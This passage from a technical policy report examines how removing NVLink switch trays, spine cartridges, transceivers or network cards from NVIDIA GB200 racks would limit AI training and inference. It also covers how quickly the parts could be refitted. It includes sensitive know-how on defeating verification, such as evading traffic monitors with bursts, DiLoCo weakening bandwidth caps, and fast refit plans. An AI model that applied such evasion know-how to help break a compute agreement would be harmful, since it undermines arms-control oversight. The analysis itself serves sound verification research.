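Removing the scale-out transceivers or cables does not affect NVLink, so all 72 GPUs can still work together at full speed. It also does not isolate the rack, because the 36 BlueField-3 cards in NVIDIA's standard design can still carry 1,800 GB/s in total. That is about 14 million times the 125 KB/s per-pod limit that Scher and Thiergart suggested.

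The newer GB300 rack has half as many BlueField-3 cards but has the same problem. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists 72 transceivers for the rack's scale-out ports, another 36 for its front-end ports, and 71 copper cables for the 1 Gb/s management network of a one-rack installation. Inspectors who removed only the 72 scale-out transceivers would leave the front-end and management connections in place.

Removing the ConnectX-7 cards has the same effect on traffic as unplugging their cables. The storage drives on those trays have their own connections. *Known Issues* describes a version of the GB200 tray with newer ConnectX-8 cards in which some drives connect through the network card, so removing that card would also disconnect those drives.

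If the BlueField-3 cards are removed as well, the 1 Gb/s ports are the only remaining network connections out of the rack. NVLink should still work, but jobs spanning several trays also need a small amount of Ethernet traffic. A service called IMEX runs on each compute tray and uses Ethernet to share information about where data sits in the GPUs' memory, while the data itself travels over NVLink. The LAN port would be fast enough for this. Blocking every Ethernet port should prevent NVIDIA's standard software from sharing GPU memory between trays, even with the switch trays and spine in place. As with the missing switch tray, though, a determined operator might overcome this software obstacle.

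### Which combinations isolate the GPUs

This table gives the best remaining speed per GPU in one direction, in GB/s. The figures assume NVIDIA's standard set of network cards and current software. Where NVLink is missing, the figures for GPUs in the same tray also assume that programs can send data through the CPUs.

| What is removed | GPUs in the same tray | GPUs in different trays | GPUs in different racks |
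|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 900 | 50 |
| (a) Some switch trays | 150 to 450 | 50 | 50 |
| (b) All nine switch trays | 150 to 450 | 50 | 50 |
| (c) The whole spine | 150 to 450 | 50 | 50 |
| (d) Scale-out transceivers or cables | 900 | 900 | 25 |
| (e) ConnectX-7 cards only | 900 | 900 | 25 |
| (e) All network cards | 900 | 900 | 0.125, shared by the tray |
| (b) or (c), plus the scale-out links | 150 to 450 | 25 | 25 |
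| (b) or (c), plus all network cards | 150 to 450 | 0.125, shared by the tray | 0.125, shared by the tray |
| (b) or (c), plus all network cards and 1 Gb/s ports | 150 to 450 | None | None |

Removing all the switch trays or the spine is enough to slow communication between the rack's GPUs, because nothing else in the rack matches NVLink's speed. But the GPUs can still exchange data with thousands of others in the larger cluster at 50 GB/s. The removal would therefore hinder work that depends on very fast links, but it wouldn't limit how many GPUs can take part.

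In a rack with two BlueField-3 cards per tray, removing only the scale-out links only halves the speed between racks. With the 200 Gb/s of front-end capacity that Patel and colleagues expected most buyers to install, the speed would fall to about 6 GB/s per GPU, an eighth of the original. Removing all the network cards makes traffic between racks at least 400 times slower, but it leaves each rack as a group of 72 GPUs with full NVLink.

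To reduce the rack to groups of four GPUs, the agreement would have to remove all the network cards and either the switch trays or the spine. Each compute tray could still do useful work through one 1 Gb/s port. Filling the tray's 744 GB of GPU memory with a model would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes, and the port could then easily carry text questions and answers. The port would also be 1,000 times as fast as Scher and Thiergart's limit, so an agreement with a limit that low would need to throttle it too.

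## How much would training and inference slow down?

A GB200 rack without NVLink would probably train a large model at one third to two thirds of its normal speed, but the training run could still use thousands of GPUs. A rack cut off from other racks would train at full speed but could use only its own GPUs. The effect on inference is harder to predict. Without NVLink, a service could lose almost none of its capacity or more than three quarters of it, depending on the model and how fast users expect answers.

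No published benchmark seems to cover a GB200 NVL72 with its NVLink removed. The best substitutes compare NVL72 racks with ordinary eight-GPU servers of the same generation. The GPUs in a B200 server have full-speed NVLink among themselves but need network cards to reach other servers, typically at 50 GB/s per GPU. These comparisons show the effect of shrinking the NVLink group from 72 GPUs to eight. Removing NVLink from a GB200 rack would leave no GPUs connected by it, so the benchmarks probably understate the slowdown.

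### Why mixture-of-experts models need a large NVLink group

Mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts, would slow down the most. DeepSeek-R1 has about 60 layers with 256 experts each, and in each layer every token uses eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. As SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* explains, each of these layers needs two exchanges between GPUs, one to send the tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts and one to bring the results back. The GPUs therefore make about 120 exchanges every time the model produces a token.

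A GPU can hide most of this traffic by working on the tokens that have already arrived while the rest are on their way. This works only if the transfer takes no longer than the arithmetic. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives the dimensions of another model, Qwen3-235B, which are enough for a rough check. Each token is a list of 4,096 numbers and goes to eight of 128 experts, so at two bytes per number:

- **Data to send, per token and layer:** 8 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 65.5 KB
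- **Time over NVLink (900 GB/s):** 0.07 microseconds
- **Time over a network card (50 GB/s):** 1.3 microseconds
- **Time for the experts' arithmetic:** about 300 million operations at the GPU's peak of 10 quadrillion per second, or 0.03 microseconds

GPUs rarely get near their peak speed, so in practice the arithmetic can last through most of an NVLink transfer, but not through most of the same transfer without NVLink, which takes 18 times as long.

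Operators could avoid the slow links by keeping all the experts on a few GPUs, but each GPU would then have to read more of the model from its memory. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 670 billion parameters. Each GPU reads about 21 billion parameters when 32 GPUs share one copy of the model, and about 84 billion when eight do. Memory reads limit how fast a model generates its answers, so the larger group produces more tokens per GPU.

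Training depends less on memory speed than inference does, because a GPU applies each expert to a large batch of tokens at once. Training still requires the same exchanges between GPUs, and it repeats them when working backward through the layers to calculate corrections to the model's weights.

### Training on eight-GPU servers

NVIDIA's *Performance* page gives training speeds for both designs with the same number of GPUs. All the models in this selection are mixture-of-experts models, and the speeds are in tokens per second per GPU:

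| Model | GPUs used | Chips compared | NVL72 racks | Eight-GPU servers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | GB200 and B200 | 4,193 | 2,815 | −33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | GB300 and B300 | 4,965 | 3,131 | −37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 | GB300 and B300 | 6,994 | 4,865 | −30% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64 | GB200 and B200 | 15,938 | 13,045 | −18% |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 | GB200 and B200 | 26,032 | 26,859 | +3% |

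The gap disappears for a model that trains on eight GPUs, since both designs keep all the traffic on NVLink. For the larger models, NVIDIA's engineers adapted the training to the smaller groups. On B200 servers, they kept each set of DeepSeek-V3's experts within eight GPUs, instead of spreading it over 64 as on the GB200 racks, and divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages instead of four. The loss of a third remained after these changes.

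Some of that loss may have nothing to do with NVLink. The cloud company Nebius ran both designs in MLPerf, the industry's standard set of AI speed tests. In its *MLPerf® Training 6.0* results, eight GPUs in a GB300 rack trained two small language models 11% to 12% faster than eight GPUs in a B300 server, although both groups had NVLink throughout. The chips may explain this difference. NVIDIA rates the rack's GPUs at about 2,500 trillion operations per second, whereas *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses 2,250 trillion for the B300. Allowing 12% for such differences reduces the loss for DeepSeek-V3 to between 25% and 29%.

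Small models lose very little speed even when they train on several servers. Nebius also compared 64 GPUs in eight B300 servers with all 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack. The rack needed 7% to 13% less GPU time (training time multiplied by the number of GPUs) for the same job, depending on the model. Its advantage was about the same on eight GPUs, so the slower links between servers made almost no difference to these models.

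Software can matter as much as NVLink does. In a newer edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* page, DeepSeek-V3 trains 17% faster on GB200 racks and 27% faster on GB300 racks than it did on the same hardware in the edition above. The newer edition has no B200 or B300 results, so it doesn't show whether eight-GPU servers improved as much.

Comparisons across chip generations are less useful. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that GB200 and GB300 racks process about three times as many tokens per GPU as the older H100. But a GB200 GPU is itself about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so most of that gain would remain without NVLink.

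### Inference depends on how fast users want answers

The value of a large NVLink group depends heavily on how many users the GPUs serve at once. With only a few users, each gets fast answers, but much of the hardware's capacity goes unused. Serving many at once produces the most tokens in total but makes each user wait longer.

SemiAnalysis measured this for DeepSeek-R1 in May 2026, with similar software on GB200 racks and B200 servers:

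| Tokens per second for each user | GB200 NVL72, tokens per second per GPU | B200 servers, tokens per second per GPU | Rack's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 times |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 times |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 times |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 times |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 times |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 times |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 times |

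At low speeds, the servers handle so many users at once that each expert has plenty of tokens to process, and groups of eight GPUs do nearly as well as larger ones. At very high speeds, so few tokens are in transit that even the slower network has spare capacity. NVLink matters most at speeds in between, where the rack can spread its experts over 32 GPUs but the servers can't do so efficiently.

The peak of 4.39 at 125 tokens per second is uncertain. The published results include no GB200 measurement between 91 and 164 tokens per second, so the peak is estimated from the points on either side. In February, an earlier test by Patel and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with the rack producing almost three times as many tokens per GPU at 60 tokens per second but having almost no advantage at 130. The hardware was the same, so software and test settings must account for the difference.

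For ordinary chat, the loss would probably be small. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek-R1 served it at about 35 tokens per second. At that speed, the May results imply that moving from a rack to eight-GPU servers would reduce capacity by about 13%. An operator that promised 125 tokens per second would lose 77%, but could recover most of that by accepting slower answers.

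Work with no deadline may not slow down at all. In NVIDIA's list of MLPerf results for DeepSeek-R1, apparently from the version of the test with no limit on response time, a 72-GPU GB200 system produced 6,752 tokens per second per GPU, while an eight-GPU B200 server produced 7,323. In NVIDIA's results for Wan2.2, a video generator, the eight-GPU server also did slightly better per GPU, by about 7% on the newer chips.

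Larger advantages for the rack often reflect other differences as well. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports a threefold gain for a model with a trillion parameters. But the rack used separate GPUs for processing prompts and generating answers, which alone raises output, and the B200 servers did not. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports a gain of nearly 50% for Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, but that comparison has the same problem.

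The rack can even do worse than eight-GPU servers when software uses its NVLink poorly. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* found that the servers produced more output per dollar on another mixture-of-experts model. The program that distributed requests had become a bottleneck on the racks, and nobody had yet written efficient software for spreading this model's experts across many GPUs.

Losing a large NVLink group therefore tends to slow the training of the largest models more than it slows ordinary chat or overnight work. Fast-response services are the exception, and an agreement that removed NVLink to restrain training would take a larger share of capacity from their providers than from a developer training DeepSeek-V3.

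### The chips NVIDIA slowed for China

Because of US export controls, developers have trained a large model with restricted links. In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). One condition for restricting a chip was the speed of its connections to other chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the threshold was 600 GB/s, summed over both directions and all connections except those to ordinary memory chips.

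The A100 reached that threshold with NVLink alone. The rule covered only chips that also exceeded a limit on computing power, so NVIDIA could keep the processor at full speed and slow only the links. It made the A800, a version of the A100 with 400 GB/s of NVLink instead of 600, and then the H800, a version of the H100 with 400 GB/s instead of 900. An H800 could still send data to the other seven GPUs in its server at up to 200 GB/s, and its network cards ran at full speed.

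DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and described the work in a technical report in December 2024. Its engineers compensated for the slower links in several ways:

- They limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crossed the network once per server, and NVLink then carried it to the right GPUs.
- They scheduled the work so that GPUs exchanged data for one batch of tokens while calculating another.
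- They reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units for handling communication.
- They avoided tensor parallelism, which would have put much more traffic on NVLink.

DeepSeek reported 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens of training, or 1,543 tokens per second per GPU. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that H100s with full-speed NVLink each performed 368 trillion operations per second when training the same model. At NVIDIA's usual count of about 260 billion operations per token, that is roughly 1,400 tokens per second. The slowed chips did at least as well as the unrestricted ones, though DeepSeek had tuned its software for a single model, while NVIDIA's software is for general use.

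DeepSeek trained one of the leading models of its day even though its GPUs' NVLink speed had been cut by more than half. Working around the slower links took skilled engineers' time and a share of every GPU's processing power, and DeepSeek might have trained even faster with full-speed links.

The US government had dropped the threshold before then. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the October 2023 rules, attributed the change to public comments, recent technology and a review of the earlier rule's effect on national security. The new rules restricted chips by computing power alone or by computing power relative to chip size. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau as saying that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The law firm Baker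 McKenzie also describes the new measures as a response to workarounds.

Removing NVLink is a much more severe restriction than the reduced NVLink bandwidth of the H800, which remained usable. DeepSeek's method relied on NVLink to distribute tokens within each server. In a GB200 rack without NVLink, that traffic would have to pass through the CPUs.

### With no NVLink at all

The Qwen3-235B figures give a rough idea of how much slower training would be. The model has 94 layers with experts. Training needs four exchanges in each, two on the way forward and two on the way back. If the experts sit on many trays and all the traffic goes through the network cards, each GPU has to send:

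65.5 KB × 4 × 94 = 24.6 MB per token

A 50 GB/s card could then support at most about 2,000 tokens per second per GPU. NVIDIA measured 5,672 on GB200 racks, so training would run at no more than 36% of its normal speed. Limiting each token to four trays, as DeepSeek did with servers, would halve the traffic and raise the limit to about 4,000 tokens per second, or 72% of normal speed. Both limits assume that the cards run at full speed and that the GPUs never wait for data. The eight-GPU servers, which still have some NVLink, reached 70% of the rack's speed on the newer chips.

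Sending each value in fewer bytes, such as one instead of two, would reduce the traffic further. Another option is to keep each group of experts inside one tray. The data would then avoid the network cards, but the connection between the two CPUs could become the bottleneck. Two GPUs sending over it at once would get 75 to 150 GB/s each, depending on which of its two published speeds is right. How well training software could use that route is unknown.

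Inference would be easier to adapt than training, because a service can run many separate copies of a model. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 340 GB at four bits per parameter, less than half of the memory in a GB200 compute tray. In the Kimi K2.5 test, groups of four B200s served a trillion-parameter model at 29 tokens per second for each user. Those GPUs had NVLink, so a tray without it would be slower, but it would have enough memory to serve the same model.

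A model that fits on a single GPU would not slow down. For models between these sizes, the slowdown would depend on how often the four GPUs need to exchange data.

### Losing the network between racks

With the ordinary network in place, developers can add racks to a training run with very little loss of efficiency. NVIDIA reports that DeepSeek-V3 training kept 98.5% of its speed per GPU when the run grew from 256 GPUs to 1,024. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave describes nearly proportional gains from 2,048 GPUs to 8,192.

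Removing the network between racks would confine each job to a single rack. Each rack would still run at full speed, but a job that would have used 1,024 GPUs would have to run on 72 and would take about 14 times as long. A job for 8,192 GPUs would take about 114 times as long. Removing NVLink would make training perhaps one and a half to three times slower. An agreement meant to prevent very large training runs would therefore achieve far more by cutting the links between racks than by removing NVLink.

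An isolated rack could still train a large model. At the GB200 speed in NVIDIA's table, its 72 GPUs would take about a year and a half to process the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V3. DeepSeek took less than two months with 2,048 H800s. The model would just fit in the rack's memory, since training it in the usual way takes about 10.7 TB and the rack has up to 13.4 TB.

### Measuring the traffic between two servers

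Capping the links' bandwidth is a milder alternative to removing them. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether traffic alone could reveal training. They rented two servers, each with two A100 GPUs and no NVLink. The GPUs within each server exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, and a 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet link connected the servers.

For training, they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a small mixture-of-experts model across all four GPUs. For inference, they generated text, images and short videos. A program on each server counted the data sent and received, and they averaged the results over five minutes:

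| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training, either model | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Training with updates shared every 500 steps | None most of the time, with peaks of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Generating text | About 0.01 MB/s |

An introductory chart in their report shows about 1 GB/s for training instead of 2 to 3 GB/s. By either figure, training used at least 100,000 times as much bandwidth as text inference. Video generation used less bandwidth than image generation because each clip took so long that the servers sent data less often.

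Sarbakysh and Moskvin set the alarm threshold at 1 MB/s, eight times the limit that Scher and Thiergart had calculated. A second alarm would go off if the servers exchanged more than 2 GB in an hour. All the inference stayed below 1 MB/s once the models had loaded, but legitimate work could still set off the hourly alarm. For example, image generation at a steady 0.7 MB/s would exceed 2 GB in about 48 minutes.

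The training run with rare updates used DiLoCo, the method that lets groups of chips train alone for many steps. DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, and the alarm still detected the run. Preventing such a run is harder than detecting it. The ordinary run's 10 TB would take about an hour and a half to send at 2 GB/s and 116 days under a hard limit of 1 MB/s, but DiLoCo's 100 GB would take only 28 hours under the same limit. By this estimate, the limit would slow the DiLoCo run about 20-fold and ordinary training about 2,000-fold. Any training method that needs less communication weakens such a cap, and reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference, which the cap is designed to permit.

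The experiment is weak evidence about real data centers because it used only four GPUs and small models, and the training was fine-tuning instead of pre-training. The text model also fitted on a single server, so the only traffic between servers was requests and answers. A service that spread one model's experts over several servers would send far more traffic between them, which could falsely trigger the alarm for training. If an agreement also capped traffic between the trays of a stripped GB200 rack, each copy of a model would have to fit on one tray's four GPUs.

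The test servers had no NVLink, so the tests also couldn't measure how much training slows down without it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that the connection within each of their servers was about 20 times slower than NVLink on a standard A100 server. But they compared a two-way speed with a one-way speed, and the connection was really about nine times slower.

The most serious weakness is that the operator controlled the monitoring software and could alter its reports. The software sampled traffic only every 15 seconds, so an operator could send short bursts between samples, at least until the hourly alarm went off. It monitored only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server, not the management network or any additional cards.

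## How are the parts taken out, and how quickly can they be put back?

Two technicians could probably take all nine switch trays out of a GB200 rack in one working day and put them back in another working day. If they also removed the spine, removal and reinstallation would each take about two days, because every compute tray has to come out first. These figures are estimates, because manufacturers publish the steps but rarely say how long they take.

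The most detailed public instructions come from Lenovo, which sells a version of the GB300 NVL72. They should apply to the GB200 with few changes, since both racks have 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and a spine of copper cartridges. The NVLink connectors are also in the same place on both, at the back of the GPU boards, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an article on NVIDIA's next rack. Screw counts and tools may differ, because several manufacturers build GB200 racks.

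### Who is allowed to do the work

NVIDIA's (2025) service manual for the GB200 rack lists only three parts that customers may replace themselves: the power supplies, the modules that manage them and the cache drives. For anything else, including the switch trays and the spine, customers have to contact NVIDIA. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* reserves the switch trays, compute trays and cable cartridges for trained technicians, and its *NVLink switch tray replacement (trained technician only)* adds that Lenovo's service division must have certified those technicians.

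These are the manufacturers' rules, not physical obstacles. Inspectors would probably want a manufacturer's help removing the parts. A government that later broke the agreement could ignore the rules and employ the people who had removed them.

### Removing and refitting a switch tray

Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* calls for a lift, an air compressor, a pump, a nitrogen cylinder and a kit for cleaning up spilled coolant. The job goes roughly as follows:

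1. Shut down the rack and disconnect the tray's external cables.
2. Open the handles on both sides of the tray, slide it forward until it stops and lift it out.
3. Take the rails off the sides of the tray.
4. Blow out the coolant with compressed air.
5. Fill the tray's cooling pipes with nitrogen, cap them and cover the NVLink connectors.

The nitrogen presumably keeps air and moisture out of the pipes during shipping or storage. The technicians drain the tray once it is out of the rack, so the compute trays can keep their coolant. Lenovo warns against having several trays open at once because the rack could tip over, so extra workers would do little to speed up a single rack, but they could work on other racks in parallel.

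According to Lenovo's *Install an NVLink switch tray to the rack*, technicians refit the tray by releasing the nitrogen, pumping in fresh coolant, sliding the tray in and reconnecting the cables. The recommended pump moves 480 gallons an hour and the coolant containers hold five liters, so the pumping takes about ten seconds. Attaching hoses and moving the tray would take most of the time.

Sources disagree on whether the rack has to be off to replace a switch tray. NVIDIA's workflow begins by powering down the entire rack, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors* describes swapping a failed tray while the rack keeps running. NVIDIA's workflow is the safer guide. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, NVIDIA presents the ability to run with switch trays missing as a feature of its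 newer rack.

### Removing and refitting the spine

The spine is behind all 27 trays, so Lenovo's *Remove a cable cartridge from the rack* starts with taking them out. The technicians then pull out the power whip (the cable that feeds the rack's power shelf), which may take two people. Next they must loosen 54 screws in a set order and lift off a support bracket before they can pull out the cartridges.

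Refitting takes longer because of the inspections. Lenovo's *Install a cable cartridge to the rack* tells technicians to uncover one connector at a time, check it for damage or dirt, and put the dust cover back immediately. Judging from the wire counts, each cartridge probably has 27 connectors, one for each tray, or 108 for the rack. Lenovo recommends that two people lift each cartridge because of its weight. After sliding the cartridges in, the technicians tighten the four corner screws and then the other 50 to a specified force, and put all the trays back.

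If an agreement requires removing the spine, it might as well require keeping the switch trays out too. Technicians have to remove the trays anyway, and leaving them out saves the work of putting them back.

### Transceivers and network cards

Technicians can unplug a transceiver by hand, without using a lift or touching the coolant. The instructions in NVIDIA's manual for one of its recent Ethernet switches, for example, are simply to unplug the optical fibers and copper cables before removing the switch. Technicians have to return each fiber to the right port when refitting, so good labels would save them more time than any tool.

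The network cards are much harder to reach. They share a cooling plate with the GPUs, so a technician would have to open the tray and partly disassemble it. Chu and colleagues describe the cables between the cards and the front ports as "extremely vulnerable to scratches", and identify internal cables as the main cause of failures when workers assemble these trays. Removing the cards could therefore damage trays that are meant to stay in use under the agreement.

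### Restarting and testing

A refitted rack needs some software work before NVLink runs again. After the operator reinstalls a switch tray, NVIDIA's workflow resets it to factory settings, reloads its software and updates its firmware. It then restarts every compute tray, confirms that all NVLink connections are active and runs a set of tests. If the tray is a new one rather than the original, the operator also has to register its network addresses, which NVIDIA's support staff normally supply.

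When the whole rack has been off, NVIDIA's *System Control and Configuration* advises starting the switch trays before the compute trays, because otherwise the compute trays may need a second restart.

The published times cover testing, factory assembly and repairs, but not the removal or refitting of trays and cartridges:

| Job | Published time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Basic stress test after servicing | About 20 minutes | NVIDIA's service manual |
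| Full test of one rack | Stops after 4 hours by default | NVIDIA's workflow |
| Assembling one GB200 or GB300 compute tray | 100 minutes to 2 hours | StorageReview; Chu and colleagues |
| Finding and fixing a fault in the spine | Hours | Semiconductor Engineering |
| Repairing a network card in a large cloud company's data centers | More than 188 hours in one case out of ten | *From ASIC to Fleet* |

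StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives an assembly time of 100 minutes for the GB300, while Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's chief executive gave a time of two hours. Both figures are for building a tray from its components. Sliding a finished tray in or out of a rack should take much less time.

The repair times in *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) include waiting time as well as hands-on work. The repair time was 188 hours, or nearly eight days, for the company's own network card and longer for other suppliers' cards. Queues, diagnosis and repeat visits can evidently take far longer than the manual work, although a government rushing to refit its racks would give the job higher priority than an ordinary repair.

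Faults in the spine are harder to predict. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, reported that the copper cabling was still unreliable after long factory tests and that operators had poor tools for tracing its faults. Semiconductor Engineering reported that repairs took about ten times as long as on the previous generation. The problem may have eased since then, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most NVLink faults at one AI developer to failed switches. But none of these operators had removed and refitted the spine, which could introduce dirt or bend the contacts.

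### A site with 100,000 GPUs

At 72 GPUs each, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,389 racks. The site would have about 12,500 switch trays, 25,000 compute trays and 5,600 spine cartridges. To estimate the labor, assume that each job takes the following number of technician-hours, meaning hours of one person's work:

- **Whole rack:** 2 to shut it down and restart it at removal, and 4 at refit, when it also needs new software and tests
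- **Switch tray:** 1 to remove and drain it, and 1 to refill and refit it
- **Compute tray:** half an hour to slide it out, and the same to slide it back, without draining it
- **Spine:** 2 to remove the bracket and cartridges, and 4 to inspect and refit them
- **Transceiver:** 1 minute to unplug it, and 2 to plug it back into the right port

Refitting only the switch trays then takes 4 + (9 × 1) = 13 technician-hours per rack. With the spine, it takes 4 + 9 + (18 × 1) + 4 = 35, because all 18 compute trays have to come out and go back again. For the whole site, with an eight-hour working day:

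technician-days = 1,389 × technician-hours per rack ÷ 8

| Parts removed | Removal, technician-days | Refit, technician-days | Refit with 200 technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-out transceivers | 210 | 420 | 2 days |
| All switch trays | 1,900 | 2,300 | 11 days |
| All switch trays and the spine | 5,400 | 6,100 | 30 days |

The first row covers only the 72 transceivers in each rack, not those at the other end of the fibers.

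The result depends most on how long it takes to move a tray. This table shows how the refit total changes when one assumption is halved or doubled:

| Assumption | Switch trays only, technician-days | Switch trays and spine, technician-days |
|---|---|---|
| Time per switch tray | 1,500 to 3,800 | 5,300 to 7,600 |
| Time per compute tray | No effect | 4,500 to 9,200 |
| Time for the spine itself | No effect | 5,700 to 6,800 |
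| Restart, software and tests | 1,900 to 3,000 | 5,700 to 6,800 |

Negotiators could replace the most important guesses with real figures by timing a pair of technicians on a single rack.

Faults would add substantially to the work only if they were common. If one rack in five had a fault that took two technicians a full day to fix, the total would rise by about 560 technician-days. If every rack had one, the increase would be about 2,800 technician-days, more than doubling the work of refitting the switch trays.

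The number of technicians determines how many days the refit takes. With 20 technicians instead of 200, refitting the switch trays would take almost four months. A large team would also need enough lifts, pumps and hoses, and up to about 60,000 liters of coolant, if each tray takes no more than one five-liter container. Labor would cost little compared with the racks. Patel and Nishball put the price of a rack at $3.1 million for the largest buyers, which comes to $4.3 billion for the site. Even at $1,000 per technician-day, labor to refit the trays and the spine would cost about $6 million.

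A government in a hurry could start training before the whole site was refitted. Training Llama 3.1 in 60 days would take only 113 racks. At the same rates, 200 technicians could refit the switch trays in that many racks in a day, or the trays and spines in two and a half days. They could plug the scale-out transceivers back in within an hour and a half.

The links between racks matter most for large training runs, but their transceivers are the quickest parts to refit, which is a serious problem for an agreement. If those links were working, the operator could start training immediately, though more slowly, and speed up as the switch trays went back in. Removing the NVLink parts would therefore delay training very little unless something else kept the racks disconnected from each other.

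### Making a refit slower

Removing the spine as well as the switch trays nearly triples the labor needed to refit a rack, from 13 technician-hours to 35. It does no lasting harm to permitted use, because the compute trays' power, cooling and network cards don't depend on the spine. The main drawback is that removal shuts down each rack for about two working days instead of less than one. Removing the spine also requires pulling out every compute tray, which creates more chances to damage one.

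An agreement could go further and require ruining the rear connectors. No published test of this seems to exist, so the effects have to be inferred from the hardware. They depend on which part's connectors are ruined.

Ruining the connectors on the spine cartridges would do the least harm. Lenovo tells technicians not to use a cartridge if any connector is damaged, missing or dirty. A damaged cartridge might still carry some signals, but NVIDIA's standard software requires all links to be working. The operator would need a new spine, and the delay would depend on how quickly someone could supply one. The GPUs would be unharmed, and the operator could restore NVLink later if the agreement allowed it.

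Ruining the connectors on the compute trays would be much harder to reverse, because the connectors are on the same circuit boards as the GPUs. Neither the original spine nor a copy would then work. Most permitted work could continue over the trays' other links. But the coolant and power connections are also at the back of each tray, so a careless worker could disable the whole tray. If the trays were already out to remove the spine, an extra 15 minutes on each would add about 780 technician-days for the site.

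To restore NVLink after that, the operator would have to replace either the connectors or the boards. A skilled workshop might be able to replace only the connectors, but how difficult that would be is unknown. Replacing the boards would mean buying 50,000, each with two new GPUs, and rebuilding 25,000 trays. At two hours per tray, the rebuilding would take about 6,300 technician-days, on top of refitting the racks. By then the operator would effectively be buying a new data center, and removing parts would have lost its main advantage over destroying chips.

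Blocking the compute trays' connectors with a plug or glue falls between these options. A removable plug would add only a few minutes per tray to a refit. Glue that nobody could remove cleanly would effectively ruin the connector. Either method would probably require removing the spine first, because a tray has to slide all the way in to reach its power and coolant, and a blocked connector would hit the spine before that point.

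Blocking the space left by the removed spine would be a weaker measure, because the operator could move the compute trays to another rack with a working spine. By the same estimates, moving 18 trays would take about 18 technician-hours, roughly half the work of refitting the original rack.

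## Who could supply replacement parts or substitutes?

If inspectors took the removed parts away, a government that broke the agreement would need replacements to refit its racks. It could buy transceivers from many companies, and several connector makers could probably build a new spine. Only NVIDIA is known to make a switch chip that works with NVLink, but more than 100,000 switch trays probably exist already, and finding some of those would be much easier than designing a new chip.

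The United States could order new parts from NVIDIA and its suppliers. China would probably have to manage without NVIDIA's help, but it has its own large electronics industry, so China is the harder test of whether the effect of removing a part would last.

### Switch trays

NVIDIA designs the NVSwitch chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. Two other Taiwanese companies, SPIL and KYEC, were already assembling and testing NVIDIA's chips more than 20 years ago, according to NVIDIA's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026). TweakTown's *NVIDIA is using Foxconn as the sole supplier of NVLink switches*, citing the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, names Foxconn as the only maker of NVLink switches for the GB200 rack. That report predates the rack's release, so NVIDIA may have added other assemblers since.

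Other companies could assemble a switch tray if they had the chips, though the work is delicate. According to Patel and colleagues, special cables inside the tray carry the 576 pairs from the rear connectors to the two chips, because so many fast signals packed into a small area of a circuit board would interfere with one another.

The chip is the main obstacle because NVLink is NVIDIA's private technology. A competent chip designer could match the NVSwitch chip's capacity of 28.8 terabits per second (Tb/s). Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, a chip for Ethernet switches, handles 51.2 Tb/s, and according to Chu and colleagues, the newest Ethernet chips from Broadcom and Cisco reach 102.4 Tb/s. But a copy of the NVSwitch would also have to follow NVIDIA's undocumented rules for addressing data, correcting errors and sharing memory between GPUs, and work with NVIDIA's drivers or modified ones. Engineers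 might work out these rules by studying captured hardware, but designing, manufacturing and debugging the chip would probably still take years.

IntuitionLabs identifies high-bandwidth memory, and the advanced packaging that joins it to the GPU, as the main limits on GB200 production. These limits would not apply to the NVSwitch, which is a single piece of silicon without such memory. It does need a substrate (the small board under the chip) and testing, and NVIDIA has been reserving capacity for both. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers that run through 2028. A new chip designer using the same suppliers would have to compete with NVIDIA for the remaining capacity, but a government could direct domestic factories to prioritize the work.

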